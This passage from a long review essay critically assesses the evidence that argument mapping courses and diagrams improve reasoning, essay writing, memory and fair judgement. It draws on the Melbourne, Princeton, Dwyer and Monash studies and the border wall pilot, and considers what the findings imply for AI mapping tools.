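Also in 2006, van den Braak, van Oostendorp and colleagues examined experiments on four programs, including the Melbourne software, in *A critical review of argument visualization tools*. They checked whether each experiment had a control group, assigned people at random and used a consistent measure. The Melbourne studies failed this check because they made no direct comparison with a control group. Even in 1999, when the Melbourne researchers tested both a traditional class and a mapping class, they reported the two gains separately without testing the difference.

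The other experiments were small. In one, 20 students used either a program called Convince Me or paper, and the beliefs of those who used the software fitted their own arguments better. In another, 33 law students built maps in a program called Questmap throughout a semester while 40 classmates worked on paper. The mapping group averaged 5.15 on a practice exam and the others 4.50, but the difference was not statistically significant. The students had also chosen their own groups.

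Van den Braak and colleagues judged only one experiment to be internally valid, meaning that its design could show what caused a difference. In that experiment, sixty students were randomly assigned to use a graph, a table or plain text while working on a science problem in Belvedere, and the three groups did not differ significantly afterwards. The reviewers noted that every significant benefit came from an experiment they could not accept as valid.

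The Belvedere experiment had only 20 students per group and a short laboratory session, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and it did not test a semester of training. The reviewers thought it reasonable to assume that the tools help, since most of the results pointed the same way. That is a generous reading of a set of small studies, given the risk of publication bias. The field needed a long course with a proper comparison group, and Princeton University later provided roughly that.

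### The Princeton seminar

Between 2013 and 2017, Cullen and colleagues taught a mapping seminar to 105 first-year students in seven groups of 15, and recruited 56 other first-years as controls.

The seminar was much more intensive than the Melbourne course. In each three-hour class, students worked in twos and threes to map passages from professional philosophy, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion, while three instructors helped them. For the first four weeks, the problem sets were maps with blanks to fill in. After that, students mapped texts from scratch, got comments on a draft and revised it before handing it in. Classes and 5.5 hours a week of problem sets added up to about 100 hours over the semester.

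All the students took one form of the LSAT Logical Reasoning section at the start of the semester and a different form 85 days later. The researchers randomly chose which form each student took first, so that a difference in difficulty between the forms could not create a gain. Seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, while controls answered 0.48 more. Cullen and colleagues report the difference, about 2.1 questions, as an effect size of 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.04.

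The 0.71 isn't directly comparable with the Melbourne figures. It matches the difference divided by the standard deviation of students' *gains*, which was about 2.9 questions, whereas the Melbourne researchers divided by the standard deviation of *scores*. Using the standard deviation of Princeton's scores on the first test, 4.1 questions, would give an effect size of about 0.52, almost the same as Melbourne's lead over its comparison classes.

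Some of the 2.1-question advantage may be regression to the mean. Any test score is part skill and part luck, so people who score low one day tend to score higher the next time, even if they have learned nothing. The seminar students started with a lower average than the controls, 15.9 against 17.4. (These averages don't quite fit the paper's overall mean of 16.8, so the true gap may have been smaller.) Across all the students, gains were about 0.4 questions smaller for each extra question right on the first test, so starting 1.5 questions higher would have reduced the controls' average gain by about 0.6 questions. When Cullen and colleagues adjusted for first scores, the seminar's advantage fell to 1.5 questions (confidence interval 0.67 to 2.34), an effect size of about 0.37 standard deviations.

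The adjustment may go slightly too far. It treats two students with the same first score as equally able, but if the seminar students were a little weaker on average, bad luck explains less of their low first scores. The true effect could then be between 1.5 and 2.1 questions. Weaker students also gained more at Melbourne, but regression to the mean is less of a worry there. Students did not get into that course by scoring badly on the test, so luck on the first test should roughly cancel out across the class.

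### Were the two groups alike?

Cullen and colleagues described the seminar and control students as having comparable skills. In *Analysis of Argument Visualization Study*, Boggess and Bendit-Shtull reanalyzed the data and found that the seminar students had significantly lower scores on the SAT, the American college admission test. The seminar students also appeared more likely to be women and less likely to be planning to major in science or engineering.

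Boggess and Bendit-Shtull tried to correct for such differences in several ways. They paired each control with a similar seminar student and adjusted for the remaining differences, which gave the seminar an advantage of 1.66 questions. They also sorted students into four bands by how likely someone with their background was to be in the seminar. Comparing students within each band gave an advantage of 1.63. Another method gave more weight to students whose group was unusual for their background, and two of its three versions gave a significant result. All of the estimates lay between 1.38 and 1.66 questions, close to the original 1.5.

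None of these methods can correct for something nobody measured, so Boggess and Bendit-Shtull asked how strong a hidden difference would have to be to undermine the result. The result could become statistically insignificant if an unmeasured trait made one of two seemingly identical students 1.6 times as likely to take the seminar and also strongly predicted improvement. They thought such a trait was conceivable. For instance, students who felt they were bad at logical reasoning might have been keener to enrol and have had more room to improve.

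Recruiting the controls mainly from students who had missed out on a place reduces the risk that eagerness explains the gap. But eagerness could still explain part of it if the people who allocated places preferred the more eager applicants.

There were more applicants than seats, so a lottery would have produced a randomised trial without turning away any more students. Cullen and colleagues say that institutional constraints ruled out random assignment. Since then, nobody appears to have published a large randomised replication of the Princeton or Melbourne course, or a preregistered one, in which the researchers commit to their analysis before seeing the data.

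### Better essays

Cullen and colleagues also checked whether the seminar helped with ordinary academic work. In one semester, the 15 seminar students and the students in a large introductory philosophy course did the same readings for one unit and wrote essays on the same topics. A grader who did not know who had written each essay, or what the researchers hoped to find, marked all 15 seminar essays and 44 randomly chosen essays from the introductory course.

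The seminar essays scored higher, with an effect size of 0.87. On nine-point scales, they averaged 7.5 for understanding the arguments and 6.7 for structure, while the other essays averaged 5.8 and 5.3. The seminar essays would also have earned better grades, averaging 3.5 grade points compared with 3.0.

This result is encouraging because writing an essay is closer than a multiple-choice test to what people do when they reason about an issue. But it is less secure than the LSAT result. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.26 to 1.48, and without an earlier essay for comparison, we can't tell whether the seminar students already wrote better. They had also applied for a small philosophy seminar and spent weeks discussing difficult texts with three instructors, while the other students attended lectures. That teaching might have improved their essays even without argument maps.

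### Why does the choice of test matter so much?

Cullen and colleagues used the LSAT because it is reliable and its scores track academic performance. They also note that the large CCTST gains had replicated in earlier research. But when students took both tests, their gains on LSAT Logical Reasoning were slight, only about a third of their CCTST gains.

Their source is a 2013 report by Neil Thomason and colleagues to IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Cullen and colleagues give no sample sizes or effect sizes from it, so it's hard to know how reliable the one-third ratio is. But Thomason taught at Melbourne and devised rules that Twardy's students used to check their maps. He would probably have preferred a better result, which makes this one more believable. Melbourne's Hunt Lab, which van Gelder directs, cites a course developed for an IARPA research project as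 part of the evidence that mapping is one of the best ways to teach reasoning. If this is the same project, people should know about the LSAT results as well.

If the same ratio held for the Melbourne course, its gain of 0.80 on the CCTST would correspond to a gain of about 0.27 on the LSAT. The Princeton controls gained 0.11 on the LSAT without any special teaching, so the Melbourne course itself might have added only about 0.15.

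Cullen and colleagues suggest that the CCTST's poor quality may partly explain the larger gains. Its questions don't measure one skill consistently, and some questions are identical or nearly identical across its two forms. The first flaw can't explain the larger gains on its own, because a noisy test adds random variation to scores, which increases the standard deviation and should make effect sizes smaller. The shared questions are a more plausible cause, since students who see a question twice may do better the second time. But the Melbourne comparison classes had that advantage too, and they gained only 0.3.

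The most likely remaining explanation is that the CCTST is closer to what mapping courses teach, even though its questions don't look like the homework. CCTST scores could also be easier to improve. The LSAT is designed to separate law school applicants, and a few more hours of practice may not help much with its harder questions.

Results on other tests fall in between or are too uncertain to help. The 1999 mapping class gained 0.39 on the Watson-Glaser, about half the later CCTST gains, but those students used a prototype. In 2000 and 2001, Donohue and colleagues also gave students a 30-minute written test. Two outside experts marked it without knowing whether a script came from the start or the end of the course. The average gain was almost 0.8, which suggests that students improved on more than multiple-choice questions. But the two markers disagreed widely. In the 2000 class, one found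 a gain of 0.54 and the other 1.13 in the same scripts. None of the comparison classes took the written test.

The Princeton seminar's LSAT gain, before subtracting the control group's gain, was 0.77, nearly three times what the one-third ratio predicts for a Melbourne-style course. The difference may come from the 100 hours of work and three instructors for 15 students, or from hidden differences between the groups. If the teaching explains it, mapping can improve performance on a demanding test, but few universities would pay to teach every student this way.

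### Do the gains last?

In April 2002, more than nine months after the course ended, the Melbourne group retested the 20 students from 2001 who came back. These students had averaged 19.3 before the course and 23.7 at the end of it, and they averaged 23.7 again at the follow-up.

Donohue and colleagues call this weak evidence that the gains are stable. The 20 volunteers came from a class of 114 and had initially scored about one question higher than the class, so they may have been the students who enjoyed reasoning most and kept doing it. They had already taken both forms of the CCTST, so the follow-up presumably repeated questions they had seen. They had also spent another nine months at university. If other students' scores rose by 0.2 or 0.3 in that time, a flat average would mean the mapping students had lost part of their lead.

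The 2003 class took its second CCTST as part of the final exam, three weeks after teaching ended, whereas the 2002 class took it in the last week of teaching. The combined results imply that the 2003 students gained about 3.9 questions, compared with 3.25 the year before. The skill evidently did not disappear within three weeks, but this is a poor test of forgetting because the students were revising for an exam.

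Cullen and colleagues report no follow-up after the 85-day test. The claim that mapping courses permanently improve people's reasoning is based only on those 20 volunteers, and will be until someone retests a full class and its controls a year later.

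## Does the diagram cause the gain, or the practice and feedback?

A mapping course changes several things at once. Students analyse dozens of arguments, often in small groups, and get quick feedback on their mistakes. Their teachers also explain what a premise is and why unstated assumptions matter, which may be new to many students. Any of this could raise reasoning scores without diagrams. The problem is obvious in the Princeton seminar, which had three instructors for 15 students, but it affects every comparison between a mapping course and a class that spent less time analysing arguments.

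Van Gelder writes that good mapping instruction, like good instruction generally, needs a graduated sequence of exercises and good feedback. A course with those features and no maps might therefore do just as well.

### What a fair test needs

To isolate the diagram's effect, a university would randomly assign students to two versions of one course, with the same texts, hours, teachers and amount of feedback. One group would draw maps. The other, an active control, would write its analysis in prose, such as "The first reason for the bike lane has two parts, and it fails if either part is false." At the end, both groups would take a test that involves no maps.

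The control group could also write outlines, such as the Mill Street argument set out as an indented list with "because" and "however". Whoever writes that list has to find the conclusion, separate the reasons from the objections and put each claim under the one it bears on. The list lacks only the boxes, lines and colours of a map, so comparing maps with outlines tests the layout, whereas comparing maps with prose also tests the effect of making the structure explicit. If maps beat prose but only matched outlines, an AI tool could offer the same benefit in a bulleted list.

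Such a trial would need roughly 175 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.3. The existing trials are much smaller.

### Maps against outlines

*The Evaluation of Argument Mapping as a Learning Tool* (Dwyer, 2011) describes the trial closest to this design, run at the National University of Ireland, Galway. Dwyer randomly assigned 101 students to two versions of a six-week critical thinking course, one with maps and one with outlines. Both versions used the same recorded lectures, and students spent about three-quarters of each two-hour class on exercises. Two facilitators each led one mapping group and one outlining group. Another 33 students took the tests but not the course. They had wanted to enrol but had timetable clashes, so the comparison with them was not randomised.

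Only 81 of the 134 students finished. On the CCTST, the mapping group's average went from 48% to 51%, the outlining group's from 44% to 50%, and the untrained group's from 41% to 43%. The three groups did not differ significantly in overall score. On the questions that tested analysis, the outliners did significantly better than the untrained students, and the mappers' advantage over the untrained students narrowly missed significance. Mappers and outliners did not differ significantly on anything the test measured.

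*The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2011) gives a slightly different account, in which the mappers also beat the untrained students at evaluating arguments. It too reports no significant difference between mapping and outlining.

This is the best direct evidence that the layout adds little, but it isn't strong. With an average of 27 students per group, the margin of error is about half a standard deviation either way, so the trial could easily have missed an advantage of 0.3 standard deviations. Students also learned fairly little from either version of the course, which left little room for a difference between the formats. Dwyer deliberately kept feedback to a minimum because it would have been hard to equalize across groups. If maps help mainly by letting a teacher see a student's mistakes, the trial removed most of that benefit.

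A later paper makes the evidence more confusing. *The effects of argument mapping-infused critical thinking instruction on reflective judgement performance* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2015) measured how well students reason about questions that have no certain answer. It seems to have used the same 81 students, split by how inclined they were to think critically. Mappers improved if they were less inclined to think critically but got worse if they were more inclined, while the more inclined students in the outlining and untrained groups improved.

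This result is too fragile to show that maps hold back keen thinkers. Splitting the 81 students into six subgroups leaves about 13 in each, and the thesis found no significant difference in reflective judgement between the three full groups. The paper also describes the students' inclination to think as a baseline measure, but according to the thesis, they filled in the questionnaire measuring it after the course.

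### An online course with no active control

Dwyer then moved the mapping course online, added weekly feedback and dropped the outlining group. Forty-three students took the course and 31 did not. Both groups took the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, which has open-ended questions about everyday situations as well as multiple-choice ones.

The mapping students' pre-post gain had an effect size of 0.81, almost exactly the Melbourne figure, but the students who took no course gained 0.55. In raw points, the two groups improved by nearly the same amount, 11.9 and 11.0. The effect sizes differ mainly because the untrained students' scores were more spread out. Dwyer suggests that the untrained students may have improved through their first year at university or through taking the same test twice. Either could also have contributed to the mapping students' gain.

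The course did seem to help with argument analysis, where the mapping students' scores rose by 1.6 points and the other students' scores fell by 1.0. *An evaluation of argument mapping as a method of enhancing critical thinking* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2012) also reports a significantly larger overall gain for the mapping class, but that doesn't match the averages in the thesis.

The trial had no active control, so it can't separate the effect of the maps from the effect of practice. Differences in how much homework students did provide a rough check on practice. The 19 students who completed at least half of the 24 exercises did not gain significantly more overall than the 24 students who completed fewer, though they improved more on problem-solving. This is weak evidence against practice explaining the whole gain, because the groups were small and the students chose how much homework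 to do.

### One course, several methods

Van Gelder's group called its theory of why mapping works the quality practice hypothesis. According to this theory, people get better at critical thinking the same way they get better at chess or the violin, through a lot of deliberate practice that is guided, gets steadily harder and comes with feedback. Mapping software, on this view, is a convenient way to organise that practice.

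*Improving critical thinking using web based argument mapping exercises with automated feedback* (Butchart, Forster and colleagues, 2009) describes an attempt to make feedback cheaper by automating it. Students highlight part of a short text and label it as the conclusion, a premise or a co-premise. The software immediately shows a green tick or a red cross, and adds a box to the map for each correct answer. Students at Monash University used it for 30 to 40 minutes a week in a one-semester course. In later semesters, the researchers taught much the same course with other methods and gave the same test, the CCTST.

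| Version of the course | Students | Pre-post gain | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping with automatic feedback | 43 | 0.45 | ±0.29 |
| Peer Instruction | 40 | 0.40 | ±0.25 |
| Mapping without automatic feedback | 41 | 0.22 | ±0.26 |
| Standard course | 65 | 0.19 | ±0.20 |

Taken at face value, these results suggest that maps do almost nothing without feedback. Mapping alone beat the standard course by only 0.03, while mapping with automatic feedback beat it by 0.26. In the Peer Instruction version, students answered multiple-choice questions during lectures by holding up flash cards, then tried to persuade a neighbour and voted again. They drew no maps in those lectures, yet gained almost as much as the best mapping class. Measured as a share of the available points, their gain was slightly larger, at 17% against 14%.

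But the apparent benefit of automatic feedback, 0.45 minus 0.22, has a margin of error of about 0.39, so the true benefit could be zero, or it could be more than half a standard deviation. Butchart and colleagues say the samples were too small for reliable comparisons. They also taught the versions in different semesters to different students, without random assignment. The two mapping versions also differed in more than feedback. The one without it used Reason!able, in which students can write their own text in the boxes and rearrange them freely.

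Melbourne students gained about 0.8 with the same program, so the software can't produce that result on its own. They usually mapped in pairs and practiced for about 10 hours, compared with 5 to 7 for the Monash students who used the automatic system. Unlike the Monash students, they could also earn marks for a good test score. Extra practice, working in pairs and greater effort could each explain part of the gap.

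Two results from Carnegie Mellon University support different answers. The university reports that students in course sections that learned argument mapping improved more at analysing philosophical arguments than students in sections that did not. However, the marking included an argument map, which would favour students who had practised drawing them. Harrell's *Teaching Argument Analysis and Representation with an Online Course* compared a long and a short version of an online mapping course. Students who did more exercises, and more varied ones, gained significantly more. Both versions taught mapping, so the diagram can't explain the difference.

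### How might a map help?

If the diagram does contribute something, it could do so in several ways, and they have different implications for AI tools.

A map might reduce the load on working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Someone listening to the Mill Street speech has to remember the accident record until they hear the claim about protected lanes that makes it relevant. A map shows the two claims side by side. If this is why maps work, they should help most with complicated arguments, and only while the map is in view. A finished map from an AI would then still provide the benefit.

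An experiment on logic puzzles supports this idea but adds a condition. In *How Diagrams Can Improve Reasoning*, Bauer and Johnson-Laird (1993) gave people pairs of statements such as "Raphael is in Tacoma or Julia is in Atlanta, or both" and "Julia is in Atlanta or Paul is in Philadelphia, or both", and asked what followed. It follows that Julia is in Atlanta, or else Raphael is in Tacoma and Paul is in Philadelphia. People find this hard because they have to keep track of several possibilities.

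In a preliminary study, some people saw the statements as diagrams, with icons showing whether an "or" allowed both options to be true. These diagrams made no difference. The main experiment used diagrams that made the alternative possibilities more explicit. With these, people answered about 35 seconds faster and drew nearly 30% more valid conclusions than with the verbal statements.

To help, a diagram therefore has to show readers something they would otherwise have to work out themselves. Putting each sentence of the Mill Street speech in a box and joining all the boxes to the conclusion might help no more than the first set of diagrams did. A bracket around the two co-premises does more, because it shows that each supports the conclusion only if the other is true. But this extrapolates from puzzles with one right answer to disputes about bike lanes, which don't have one.

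Maps may also help by making gaps visible, which prompts people to check them. The Belvedere experiment gives some evidence for this. In *Learning by Constructing Collaborative Representations*, Suthers and Hundhausen (2001) asked 30 pairs of students to investigate the cause of a neurological disease on Guam, using a table, a graph or plain text. The students read 15 pages of evidence and could not return to earlier pages, so they had to record what mattered. The table had a cell for every combination of evidence and hypothesis, and an empty cell could prompt the pair to decide whether that evidence supported that hypothesis.

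Pairs using the table devoted 27% of their relevant talk and actions to such questions, compared with 15% for the graph and 10% for plain text. The table differed significantly from both the graph and text, but the graph did not differ significantly from text. So the format changed what people discussed, and the table, which is not an argument map, changed it most.

The extra discussion did not clearly improve results. The table, graph and text groups scored 69.1%, 69.0% and 67.7% on a multiple-choice test of what they remembered. Their essays averaged 79, 68 and 60 points out of 173, but with only ten pairs in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. Suthers and Hundhausen point out that students had used the tools for less than an hour. Suthers et al. later reported that table users spent too much effort on unimportant relations, and that work done in the graph influenced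 the essays most.

If gaps in an argument map help people reason, a finished map could be worse than an unfinished one. An AI that fills in every cell leaves the user no gaps to notice. It could instead mark where a premise is missing and ask the user to supply it.

A third explanation is that practice builds mental templates for the structure of arguments. Students who have bracketed fifty pairs of co-premises may start to look for a missing co-premise without being told to. This would explain gains on tests without maps. If this explanation is right, gains should also grow with practice, as Harrell found, and outlining should work about as well as mapping because both teach the same structure, which is consistent with Dwyer's results. Giving users a finished map would be a poor substitute because they would get no practice.

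Finally, maps may help because they let teachers see mistakes. A student can write "Mill Street is dangerous and protected lanes prevent accidents" without understanding that each claim needs the other. On a map, the student has to choose between one bracket and two, and a teacher can easily spot the wrong choice. If this explains the gains, mapping with feedback should beat mapping without it, and mapping without it should do little better than an ordinary course. The Monash averages fall in that order, although the differences could be due to chance.

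If this last explanation is right, an AI would probably help more by correcting users' maps than by drawing maps for them. The Monash software could do simple automatic correction as early as 2004, but a lecturer first had to map every text as an answer key, and preparing eight to ten arguments took up to a few hours. The software also marked students against a single answer, though many texts have more than one reasonable map. A language model could comment on a map of any text without an answer key, but users would need a way to know when its corrections were wrong.

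### Building a map or being given one

Researchers have compared building and receiving diagrams most directly in work on causal diagrams, which show causes and effects rather than how claims support each other. In one experiment, undergraduates predicted the effects of policies using plain text, text with a correct diagram, or text with a tool for drawing their own. Students given the correct diagram made more correct inferences than either other group. On a further text-only test, the students who had practised drawing diagrams did best, even though they drew none during it.

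We would expect this pattern if a well-laid-out diagram helps people while they look at it, and building one teaches them something they keep. An AI tool could then help people make decisions but teach them little.

Experiments on memory partly support the idea that the diagram itself helps. Dwyer found that students remembered more of an argument immediately after reading it as a map than as text, but reading the map did not improve comprehension or give a lasting advantage in recall. In another experiment, students who constructed maps or outlines remembered more immediately afterwards than students who summarised the text, but maps did no better than outlines. The students had only a 50-minute introduction to mapping, so more training might have changed the results.

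Partly finished maps are a compromise that may lose some of the benefit of building one from scratch. In a study of concept maps summarised by the University of Maine at Presque Isle, 226 undergraduates filled in blanks, arranged shuffled concepts, built their own maps or wrote summaries. Those who built a map alone and then discussed it with others learned most, especially when tested later. Completing or arranging a ready-made map led to shallower conversations, with little argument. Letting users edit an AI's draft may therefore not be enough to keep them thinking.

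In *From learner-built to expert concept maps*, Khudhur, Furtado and colleagues tried a version in which learners do more of the work. Their software breaks an expert's map into pieces, which learners use to build their own. It then shows where the two maps differ, and learners correct theirs until they match. A language model could supply the pieces, but making learners reproduce its map is harder to defend when the issue is contested, because they would be learning the model's framing as well as practising the skill.

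Recent work on AI in classrooms has not settled this question. *Lessons from Real-World Deployment of a Cognition-Preserving Writing Tool* (2026) describes how students combined visual planning, ideas from an AI and their own drafting when writing arguments. They actively used the planning features, which suggests that students don't always let the AI do the work. But the study covered how students used one tool, and it did not compare students who built maps with students who received them.

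*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) brings together randomised experiments with a more useful design, in which students have AI help during a task and later take a test without it. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment comparing students who build argument maps with students who get them from an AI. The experiment would also need a third group that gets the same content in plain text, and two tests, one with the materials in view and one some weeks later without them. If students with AI-drawn maps did best on the first test and worst on the second, the tool would be better suited to helping someone decide how to vote than to teaching reasoning.

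## Does reading someone else's map lead to fairer judgement?

Reading a finished map gives no practice in mapping, so the map has to help by making that particular argument easier to follow. To judge more fairly, readers would have to understand the argument better than they would in prose, and that understanding would have to reduce the influence of their existing opinions. Researchers have tested understanding several times, with disappointing results. They tested the influence of existing opinions in one small pilot, and the result was more promising.

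### What readers remember and understand

In the largest of these experiments, Dwyer gave 400 first-year psychology students ten minutes to study an argument about whether computers can think. Some read ordinary text, some a black-and-white map, and some a map with green reasons and red objections. Each format came in 30-claim and 50-claim versions. Dwyer then took the materials away, showed the students statements from the argument, and asked them to recall the reason or objection that went with each.

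Map readers remembered more than text readers, with an effect size of 0.34 for the colour map and 0.28 for the black-and-white one. The two kinds of map did not differ significantly. Recall was low overall, with text readers averaging 6.4 points out of 28 on the 30-claim version and colour-map readers 7.9. The test format also favoured map readers, because each question was a statement followed by "because" or "but" and some blank lines, much like a map with an empty box.

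The students then took a comprehension test, deciding whether each of 12 claims supported or opposed the idea that computers can think. Dwyer found no significant difference between maps and text on this test. But the six groups averaged between 6.5 and 7.3 correct answers, and guessing would give about 6. With averages so close to chance, the test could hardly have detected a benefit from maps.

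The colours may even have misled some readers. If a map marks every reason green, a reason for an *objection* is green too, although it counts against the main conclusion. A student who remembered only the colour of that box would think it supported the conclusion.

*An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2013) found the same pattern among 131 students, some studying in a lecture hall and others alone in a booth. In both settings, map readers remembered about two points more than text readers but did no better at comprehension.

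A second experiment in that paper tested whether the memory advantage lasts. In it, 286 students had 15 minutes to study an argument about whether aggression has biological causes, and 199 of them came back a week later for a retest. The table gives their average recall scores out of 24.

| Version | Text, same day | Map, same day | Text, a week later | Map, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 claims | 7.8 | 10.8 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
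| 50 claims | 5.3 | 6.5 | 3.9 | 4.1 |

On the short version, the map's advantage was about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the day and a third of one a week later. On the long version, it had almost vanished after a week. Overall, the formats no longer differed significantly by then, though this comparison is rough because nearly half of the students who read the 50-claim map missed the retest.

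Dwyer and colleagues expected maps to help most with the longer argument, because it puts more strain on working memory. In this experiment the averages went the other way, although the difference could easily be due to chance. That is a discouraging sign for anyone who hopes maps will make very large debates manageable.

The same paper includes the comparison in which maps did not do significantly better than outlines. The 136 students either wrote a summary or only filled in 12 blanks in a partly finished map or outline. Recall averaged 9.4 points for the map, 7.8 for the outline and 4.8 for the summary. The map's lead over the outline was about 0.45 standard deviations, so a larger study might well find it significant.

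Readers with more training might get more out of a map. In *Effectiveness of computer-assisted argument mapping for comprehension, recall, and retention*, Eftekhari and Sotoudehnama (2018) taught mapping to 120 Iranian students of English over 12 sessions, using either software or pen and paper. All the students then spent 15 minutes reading a map. The software group did better on recall and comprehension, and on a further test within two weeks. Because no group read plain text, the study is evidence for software over paper but doesn't show whether trained readers understand maps better than prose.

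Dwyer's students also could not see the map while answering, so the memory results matter more for a student revising for an exam than for a voter. The comprehension results are harder to dismiss, but a better test would let people look at the map or text while they answered. It would also have them answer harder questions than which side a claim is on, such as which parts of the case for the Mill Street bike lane would still hold if protected lanes did not prevent accidents.

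### The border wall experiment

Readers who understand an argument may still judge it by whether they like its conclusion. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes an experiment in which people rated good and bad arguments on eight political topics. They could tell the good arguments from the bad, but their agreement with an argument affected their ratings about three times as much as its quality did.

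In *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study*, Cullen and Sharma tested whether a map reduces this bias. Simon Cullen also led the study of the Princeton mapping seminar. Cullen and Sharma theorize that prose overloads readers, who cope by replacing the author's argument with a rough summary. If readers dislike the conclusion, their summary is likely to be unfair, and they reject that instead of the argument. A map should, in their view, make the summary unnecessary.

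The researchers recruited North Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They chose the proposed wall on the US border with Mexico as the topic because these workers lean liberal, so most would be inclined to reject the case for it. The argument, taken from an essay by Hrishikesh Joshi, is that a wall is morally no different from a visa requirement.

Participants first answered questions about their feelings towards the other political side and took a short test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people stop to question a tempting but wrong answer. On seven-point scales, they rated their support for the wall, how morally bad people on the other side were, how confident they were in their own view, and how happy the idea of the wall made them. The researchers then randomly assigned them to read the argument as prose or as a map with the same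 content, and promised a bonus for doing well on a comprehension quiz. Afterwards, participants repeated the four ratings and rated how intelligent the argument was.

Among people who read the prose, opponents of the wall thought the argument less intelligent than supporters did. Cullen and Sharma did not find this gap among people who read the map. Opponents rated the argument higher as a map than as prose (effect size 0.63, 95% confidence interval 0.20 to 1.1).

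To test whether the map's effect came simply from looking clever, the researchers rearranged the claims without regard to their logic, producing a similar-looking diagram that contained no argument. With this jumbled map, the gap between supporters and opponents returned. Supporters gave it 4.8 for intelligence and opponents 3.6, a difference of 0.64 standard deviations. The jumbled map and the prose did not differ significantly on any measure.

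The jumbled map is a clever control, but it has two weaknesses. Cullen and Sharma compared it with the prose but not with the real map, and the claim that structure matters depends on that second comparison. The jumbled map's design might also have impressed people while its incoherence confused them, so that the two effects cancelled out. A neat outline of the same claims would have been a useful addition.

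The result for the jumbled map is also odd because people thought a diagram with no argument in it was about as intelligent as a coherent essay. Either the prose readers had not followed the essay's logic, as the researchers' theory predicts, or people were rating the individual claims and paying little attention to how they fitted together.

### How far to trust the pilot

About 190 people took part in the comparison between map and prose, but the width of the confidence interval suggests that only about 40 opponents of the wall read each version. Some other results come from even smaller groups. Among opponents who did poorly on the reflection test, map readers judged supporters of the wall less morally bad than prose readers did, with an effect size of 0.87. The confidence interval for that effect runs from 0.20 to 1.53, which implies about 20 people per version. Opponents who did well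 on the test showed no such difference.

Another problem is the number of tests. Cullen and Sharma analysed four ratings, the changes in those ratings, and the intelligence rating. For each, they tested whether the map had an effect and whether that effect varied with people's reflection scores and their hostility to the other side. That makes roughly 36 tests, and about two would look significant even if maps did nothing. The main result (p ≈ 0.001) is strong enough to survive a strict correction for this, but the result about moral judgement is not.

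Cullen and Sharma also don't report scores on the comprehension quiz. The scores matter because, in theory, maps reduce bias by making arguments easier to understand, and Dwyer's experiments found no gain in understanding. If map readers did no better on the quiz, something else must explain their higher ratings.

The researchers described the study as a pilot and planned to repeat it with other topics. Their report is unpublished, and nobody appears to have published a replication. For now, the study justifies running a larger one, but it is too weak to support telling users that maps will make them less biased.

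### Fairer, or just more persuaded?

Reading the map also raised opponents' support for the wall more than reading the prose did, by 0.28 points compared with 0.06 on the seven-point scale. The effect size for the difference is 0.42, with a confidence interval from zero to 0.84. Opponents became slightly happier about the idea of a wall after reading the map (+0.21) and slightly less happy after reading the prose (−0.12).

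Some movement towards an opposing argument is normal. *Confronting core issues* cites recent studies in which people rarely hardened their views when challenged. But here the same argument, in the same words, seems to have moved people further when it was presented as a map.

Cullen and Sharma see this as a promising way to reduce political polarisation, and they could be right. If opponents had been dismissing a decent argument because they disliked its conclusion, a shift of a quarter of a point may be a correction. But the map showed only the case for the wall. Someone who then read an equally clear map of the case against it might have shifted back, or ended up more opposed to it than before. A campaign group could therefore use the same technique to make its own case more persuasive, and its readers would feel, with some justification, that they had understood the argument well.

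A higher rating for an opponent's argument is a sign of fairness only if the argument deserves it. To separate fairness from persuasion, researchers would need to show readers from both sides a sound argument and a flawed one, each as prose and as a map. If maps make people fairer, readers should rate the sound argument higher as a map than as prose and the flawed one lower, because the map would make a missing premise or irrelevant reason easier to see. If both ratings rise, the map is just more persuasive. The pilot used one argument, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

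Even when a map shows both sides, readers may not give them equal attention. *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts* tracked where people looked as they read conflicting information about genetically modified food. They spent a greater share of their time on information that favoured their own side, and returned to it more often. The more lopsided their attention was, the more their own arguments afterwards tended to favour their initial view. The study used texts rather than maps. A map makes the other side's case easier to find, though its colours also make it easier to skip.

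### How layout reveals the mapmaker's side

A map that includes every argument can still favour one side. In *Show me your opinion*, Van Amelsvoort and Maes (2016) gave 20 students at Tilburg University 12 cards with arguments, six for and six against, about either violent video games or the internationalisation of universities. Each student had to use all 12 cards in a diagram meant to convince a board of the side the researchers had assigned.

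The students had no training in this, but they used many of the same tricks. Fourteen drew boxes around arguments, and all fourteen drew more boxes for their own side. Fifteen used arrows, which pointed mostly or entirely towards their own side's arguments. In eight of the nine rectangular diagrams, the student's own side was on the right, where people reading left to right finish. Only three emphasised their own arguments by changing the text, for example by underlining it.

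Another 94 students looked at 17 of these diagrams and guessed which side each mapmaker was on. With the original diagrams and unlimited time, they were right 79% of the time. When van Amelsvoort and Maes scribbled over the text to make it unreadable, another group was still right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without text or colour, accuracy fell to 58%, which could have been luck. So colour and layout together revealed a good deal about the mapmaker's position.

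The students also explained their guesses. For the original diagrams, 90% of explanations mentioned the content, 36% colour, 24% the quantity of material on each side, and 9% its size. One student who saw a version without boxes or arrows decided that the mapmaker was against because "there are more counter arguments", although every diagram contained six arguments for each side.

These mapmakers were trying to persuade, and the readers were guessing someone else's opinion instead of forming their own. Van Amelsvoort and Maes still warn that the same cues could affect readers of supposedly neutral diagrams, such as a newspaper's overview of a debate with arguments for on the left and against on the right. A designer has to put one side last, and readers may take that side to be the conclusion.

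### More boxes, more support

*How number and size of text boxes in argument diagrams affect opinions* (van Amelsvoort and Schilperoord, 2018) describes four experiments on how these features affect readers' own choices. In the first, participants saw empty boxes, imagined that they contained arguments, and decided whether they would be for or against. They tended to choose the side with more boxes, larger boxes, or both.

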